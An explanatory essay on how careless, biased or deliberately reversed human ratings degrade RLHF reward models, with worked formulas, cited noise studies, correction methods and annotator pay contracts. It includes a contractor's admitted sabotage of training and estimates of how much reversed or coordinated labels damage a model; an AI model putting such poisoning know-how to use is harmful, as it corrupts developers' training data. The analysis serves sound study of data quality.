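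People who dislike AI don't always do bad work. One of the GlobalLogic raters thought highly educated colleagues were being underpaid to build a model the world didn't need, but was still doing the job. Most of the raters Bansal interviewed avoided using chatbots, and many discouraged friends and family from using them, because they knew how companies made them. People with such low opinions of AI might see careful rating as the best way to stop it from harming anyone, though the fourth contractor drew the opposite conclusion from a similar dislike.

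Fear of replacement may reduce effort even when people aren't training AI. *担心被AI取代，员工会出现“道德脱钩”？* (2026), a Chinese article from 人民网 on whether such fears loosen people's moral standards, describes a study of workers in 18 industries. Those who worried about losing their jobs to AI were more likely to slack off, arrive late or even take a colleague's lunch. The study was a survey, so the fear may not have caused the behaviour. People in badly run companies might both expect to be replaced and care less about their work. But if fear makes people generally careless, a frightened copywriter might do worse work for a human editor as well as for a chatbot.

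Interviews with annotators can't show how much each cause contributes, because nearly all hired annotators know their work is for AI, which leaves no comparison group. If they cut corners, their accounts alone can't show whether they would have done the same for a person.

Most of GlobalLogic's early raters had been teachers, and others had been writers, so many have judged essays or drafts for someone who would read their comments. Journalists could ask them how they used to handle a dull essay at the end of a long evening, and how they now handle a dull answer from Gemini. Some would remember being more careful than they were, and a pupil who might complain about a mark is a different audience from an anonymous reader. Still, if a former teacher said they had skimmed essays too, that would be a reason not to blame their skimming of Gemini's answers on knowing that a machine will use the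 ratings.

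## Calculating what careless, shifted or reversed ratings do to a reward model

Some annotators admit to guessing, rushing or choosing the worse answer on purpose. How badly this harms a chatbot depends on how often annotators do it and whether their errors cancel out. Guessing mostly costs a developer money, but a bias that annotators share can teach the reward model the wrong preference.

### Annotators who toss a coin

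In Liu and colleagues' model, annotators judge a share η of pairs carefully and toss a coin for the rest. If a careful reader chooses letter A with probability p, one of these annotators chooses it with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2

Suppose 80% of careful readers prefer letter A, and annotators judge 70% of pairs carefully and choose at random on the rest. The probability that an annotator chooses A is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3/2 = 0.71. Letter A still scores higher, but the gap between the letters' Bradley-Terry scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds, falls from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90. Two annotators also agree less often, on 59% of such pairs instead of 68%.

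Coin tosses pull every preference towards an even split but never past it, so with enough labels the reward model should still rank both letters correctly. But they shrink large gaps more than small ones, which can distort trade-offs. Suppose 99% of careful readers reject a letter because of an invented job, which corresponds to a reward gap of 4.60, and each of three style improvements adds 1.39. A plain, honest letter should beat a dishonest one with all three improvements, because 4.60 is more than 3 × 1.39. If annotators judge only 70% of pairs carefully and toss a coin for the rest, the penalty for the invented job falls to 1.68 and the three improvements together add 2.69, so the dishonest letter wins.

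This assumes that the reward model learns about each feature from separate pairs and adds up the results. If annotators also compared the two letters directly, their labels would push the scores back towards the right order.

### The price of inattention

Coin-toss ratings matter most when a preference is nearly even. Suppose 55% of careful readers prefer letter A, which is 5 points from an even split. If a share η of the ratings are attentive and the rest are coin tosses, the distance shrinks to 5η points. Random variation in a sample of n labels is proportional to 1/√n, so the developer needs about 1/η² times as many labels for the preference to stand out as clearly.

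With careful annotators, a developer would need about 780 labels for a good chance of detecting the 55% preference, compared with about 1,600 if the attentive share were 70%. If 80% of careful readers preferred A, the same drop in the attentive share would also roughly double the number, from 19 to 42. Developers rarely collect hundreds of labels for one pair, but a reward model combines evidence from similar pairs, so the same reasoning applies roughly to the whole data set.

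By this calculation, if knowing that only an algorithm would use their work lowered annotators' attentive share from 70% to 64%, a developer would need about 20% more labels to learn close preferences equally well. That would be expensive on a large project, but it wouldn't make the feedback useless.

### Annotators who choose the worse answer

Deliberate reversal does twice as much damage as guessing. If annotators reverse a share α of their judgements, they choose letter A with probability

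p − α(2p − 1)

With p = 0.8, reversing 5% of labels lowers the probability to 0.77. Answering 10% at random has the same effect, because half of the random answers match what the annotator would have chosen anyway.

| Attentive share | Share of reversed labels that does the same damage | Probability of choosing A | Score gap | Labels needed for close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 × |
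| 90% | 5% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 1.2 × |
| 70% | 15% | 0.71 | 0.90 | 2 × |
| 50% | 25% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 4 × |
| 20% | 40% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 25 × |

One contractor told 404 Media that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. If one annotator in 100 did this on every pair, the developer would need only about 4% more labels. Saboteurs could do more harm in a small specialist project. If one of ten lawyers always reversed their judgements, the project would need 56% more labels. People who coordinate to promote a particular kind of answer shift the preferences in the data towards it, as well as weakening them.

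### A lean that everyone shares

Suppose 60% of annotators normally choose a friendly cover letter over a formal one, but only 40% choose it when they know they are training a chatbot.

A developer who collects 11 labels still has about a 25% chance of finding a majority for the friendly letter. With 101 labels the chance is about 2%, and with 1,001 it is practically zero. If the developer wants to know which letter people ordinarily prefer, collecting more labels makes a wrong answer more likely.

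*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to explain how a reward model learns such a shift. If the reward model fits the altered preferences exactly, the gap between its scores changes by the same amount as the log-odds of those preferences. Here the friendly letter's score would go from 0.41 ahead to 0.41 behind. Training the chatbot to earn high scores can then make the bias more obvious in its answers. The shift might affect only some kinds of request, so a developer who checked only other kinds could miss it.

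Careless annotators can bias ratings in the same direction even if they have no opinion about machines. Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer the shorter of two letters, but annotators read only 70% of pairs and choose the longer letter on the rest. They choose the shorter letter 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, so the reward model learns the opposite of what careful readers want. If annotators instead chose the letter on the left for the pairs they don't read, the developer could randomise the letters' positions so that the habit favoured neither length, but this doesn't correct a habit that depends on the text.

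### What happens in training

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by adding errors to preference data. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained small language models to summarise posts and hold conversations. They treated a larger scoring model's preferences as correct and made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They then measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than one from the same model before this training.

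When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it made the model slightly worse when half were wrong.

In the table above, reversing 30% of labels would be equivalent to an attentive share of 40%, so these results suggest that training can still work despite a lot of random guessing. But the scoring model always scored one answer higher, whereas careful people often disagree. Real annotators' guesses would therefore weaken preferences that were already less clear. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong, but some of those workers may have had different tastes from the people who defined the right answer.

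*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some or all of the labels in a reward model's training data with random ones. With clean data, the model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. It scored 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half random, and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them random. Preferences about safety held up particularly well, perhaps because people find dangerous answers easier to recognise than slightly dull ones. The paper also found that exaggerating or understating the strength of all the ratings did little harm.

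More data also seems to help, as the formula predicts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) ran a simulation that drew labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. Performance still improved with scale roughly as the theory predicted, although the fit was a little looser. The researchers suspect that the errors need more comparisons to average out.

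### Damage that accuracy doesn't reveal

A developer who checks only whether the reward model prefers the right answer could overlook the damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in a data set of 160,800 pairs and trained reward models of two sizes. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between the two answers' scores halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one. This is broadly what the formula predicts, since random errors shrink the gap long before they change which answer scores higher.

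To see whether the smaller gaps mattered, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers, then scored its choices with a reward model trained on clean labels. The more labels had been swapped, the less the choices improved on random picks, and with half the labels swapped they didn't improve at all. Every reward model still gave its own choices higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, even if the scores are meaningless. Developers therefore can't use a reward model's own scores to judge whether it learned from good labels.

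Randomly swapping 30% of the labels also raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29. The model seems to have relied more on length as the labels became less informative about quality. Reward models may rely on length and similar features even without added errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that, in tests designed to isolate features such as padding, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. Careless rating that favours neither answer might therefore still teach a chatbot to be long-winded.

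Asking annotators to explain their choices may not expose the errors. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers and, four times per person, presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants objected in only 9% of the 200 cases. In the others, many justified a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising details of the answer they had rejected.

### When carelessness depends on the pair

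The simple formula assumes, as Liu and colleagues do for simplicity, that annotators are equally attentive to every pair. But people probably skim long letters more than short ones. Suppose an annotator judges 90% of short pairs carefully but only 50% of long ones, which averages 70% if there are equal numbers of each. An 80% preference then produces a score gap of 1.21 between short letters and 0.62 between long ones, so the reward model would learn that quality matters about half as much in long letters.

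Careless people may still notice obvious faults. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative model in which carelessness multiplies every score gap by the same number, θ, between 0 and 1. With θ at about 0.65, annotators in this model choose letter A 71% of the time when 80% of careful readers prefer it, the same rate as annotators who toss a coin on 30% of pairs. But when 99% of careful readers would reject a letter, annotators in this model reject it 95% of the time and the coin tossers 84%.

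Whether the honest letter beats the dishonest one with three improvements in style depends on which model of carelessness is right. If carelessness shrinks all gaps in proportion, the honest letter still wins, but easy gold questions would be worse at catching this carelessness. A developer could test which model fits better by comparing annotators' results on obvious gold pairs with their consistency on harder pairs.

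Errors that depend on the pair of answers being compared can do far more damage than random ones. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reversed labels according to features of the answers, such as their length. They compared standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, with a version that estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. The table shows the results for a small model trained on one of their two data sets. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the model ranked correctly. The win rate is how often a language model used as a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those from before preference training.

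| Labels reversed | Standard DPO: accuracy | Standard DPO: win rate | Error-aware DPO: accuracy | Error-aware DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 99.6% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 99.2% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 98.1% | 82.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 99.0% | 87.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

Reversing 10% of labels in this way made standard training worse than no preference training, although accuracy was still above 93%. On the second data set, raising the error rate from 0% to 40% reduced accuracy from 68% to 52% but barely changed the win rate (67% to 64%), so neither measure can substitute for the other.

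The error-aware method had an advantage it would lack on a real project. Xu and colleagues reversed every label whose calculated chance of error exceeded a threshold, so the errors followed a fixed rule that a program could learn. An annotator who skims some long letters late in the day makes less predictable errors.

Errors on close pairs may be especially harmful. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward model lost nearly all its useful signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left much of it intact. This is worrying because people are most likely to skim or change their minds when two answers are similar. But real carelessness should do less damage than reversing every close pair, because someone who guesses still gets about half of them right.

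### Repairing the data afterwards

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, it can correct for the errors during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for this that uses ε, the share of reversed labels:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded label − ε × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

When 15% of labels are reversed, the damage is the same as if only 70% of the labels came from attentive raters, so the formula divides by 0.7. Dividing restores the full gap between letters on average, but it magnifies the random variation, so the developer still needs about twice as many labels. When 50% are reversed, the labels contain no information to recover, and the formula divides by zero.

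The correction also assumes the same error rate for every pair. When Xu and colleagues applied it to their uneven errors, it raised accuracy from 83.5% to 87.8% with 20% of labels reversed, but slightly lowered it with 40% reversed. Developers would do better with a separate rate for each pair. According to *CleanRM* (2026), which studies feedback such as likes and clicks, these rates generally can't be worked out from the faulty feedback alone. It calibrates the estimates with a small set of feedback known to be correct.

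If several people label each pair, a developer can also estimate how reliable each annotator is. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) start with a rough estimate of the preferred answers and measure how well each annotator's labels match it. They then give more influence to annotators whose labels match better, re-estimate the answers and repeat until the results settle. During training, they give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

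In a data set with 227 annotators, the average reliability score was 0.65 out of 1, and most fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Some of the lowest scores went to people who had labelled very few pairs, so those scores may be a poor measure of their care. With these adjustments, one model's win rate on a test of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, and another's on an easier test rose from 73.1% to 80.1%. Some other combinations of model and training method got slightly worse.

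Weighting annotators by reliability penalises careful people with unusual tastes, as does removing those who often disagree with the majority. If most annotators lean towards formal letters because they are training a chatbot, the few who kept their everyday standards would look careless. The weighting would then strengthen the shared lean towards formality.

Shared errors can sometimes be corrected. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), three of the four responses to each question reflected a cognitive bias. Reward models trained with the same assumed reliability for all feedback, or with randomly varied reliability, chose the unbiased answer at most 10% of the time. A reward model trained with reliability adjusted by a model of cognitive bias chose it 49% of the time on one data set and 68% on another. The researchers could tell that the correction worked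 because they knew an unbiased answer to each question, but there is no such answer for how formal a cover letter should be.

### Paying annotators to pay attention

Developers can also try to prevent carelessness through pay. In Liu and colleagues' model, the company first announces how pay will depend on its checks, and the annotator then chooses the attentive share, η, by weighing expected pay against effort. Each extra point of attention takes at least as much effort as the last. The company can't observe η directly, only the results of n checks.

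Checking annotators by having an expert relabel some of their pairs takes a lot of the expert's time. On three of the four data sets that Liu and colleagues studied, the expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to tell good work from bad reasonably well, because honest people disagree on so many pairs. An annotator might label only 1,000 pairs a week.

Repeating pairs is cheaper. The model gives the probability that an annotator chooses the same answer both times as

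½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful readers who change their minds. The formula assumes that people who read a pair carefully the first time do so again the second time. If lapses are independent instead, someone with an attentive share of 70% and settled preferences would match on 75% of repeated pairs, not 85%. A company that relied on the formula would put their attentive share at only 49%.

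Suppose an annotator could earn $600 a week elsewhere and would need another $200 × η² to make up for the effort of paying attention. The company wants η = 0.9, and careful readers rarely change their minds (δ = 0.02). The company could pay a base of about $71, plus $7.35 for each percentage point of repeated pairs on which the annotator's two ratings match. At η = 0.9, 94.1% would match and the annotator would earn about $762, which just covers the $600 and $162 for the effort. Any other level of attention would leave the annotator worse off, counting both pay and effort.

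If the annotator cares only about average earnings, this contract works as well for the company as observing attention directly, no matter how few pairs the company repeats. But most people dislike unpredictable pay. With 50 repeated pairs, luck would typically move this annotator's weekly pay up or down by about $24, and the company would have to pay extra to compensate for the risk. With 200 repeated pairs, the typical swing would fall to $12.

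Liu and colleagues compare this linear contract with a bonus for passing a threshold. For each, they calculate how far the company falls short of the result it could get if it could see attention directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the linear contract and 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore cut the shortfall to about 25% of its original size under the linear contract, but only to about 44% under the bonus.

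The bonus does worse because annotators respond to more accurate checks by aiming closer to the threshold. An annotator who needs 90% consistency to earn the bonus might aim for 96% when the company repeats few pairs, to allow for bad luck, but only 92% when it repeats many. The linear contract has no threshold to aim for. No other type of contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n, although some might start with a smaller shortfall.

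These results come from proofs and simulations, so nobody yet knows how annotators would respond to the two contracts. The follow-up paper by Liu and colleagues recruited 90 annotators, but it compared types of test question rather than contracts. Gold pairs that looked like ordinary work separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious instructions to pick a certain answer.

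Paying for consistency alone would be risky. An annotator who always chose the longer letter would match on every repeated pair and earn about $805 in the example, with almost no effort. This case doesn't arise in the model because inattentive annotators are assumed to choose at random. A company would also need gold pairs in which the longer letter is clearly worse. Even with both checks, it would pay a premium to an annotator who had a good chatbot do the work.

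The model also leaves out any concern for who will use the work. Suppose that helping a human reader was worth $40 × η a week to the annotator in the example. The company could get 90% attention by paying $6.53 per point of consistency. If the annotator found out that a machine would use the labels, and stopped caring about the result, they would lower their attention to 80% at the same rate of pay. The company would need about 27% more labels to learn close preferences equally well, or it could go back to paying $7.35 per point. But if the annotator started choosing formal letters because a machine would learn from them, paying more for consistency would not change that.
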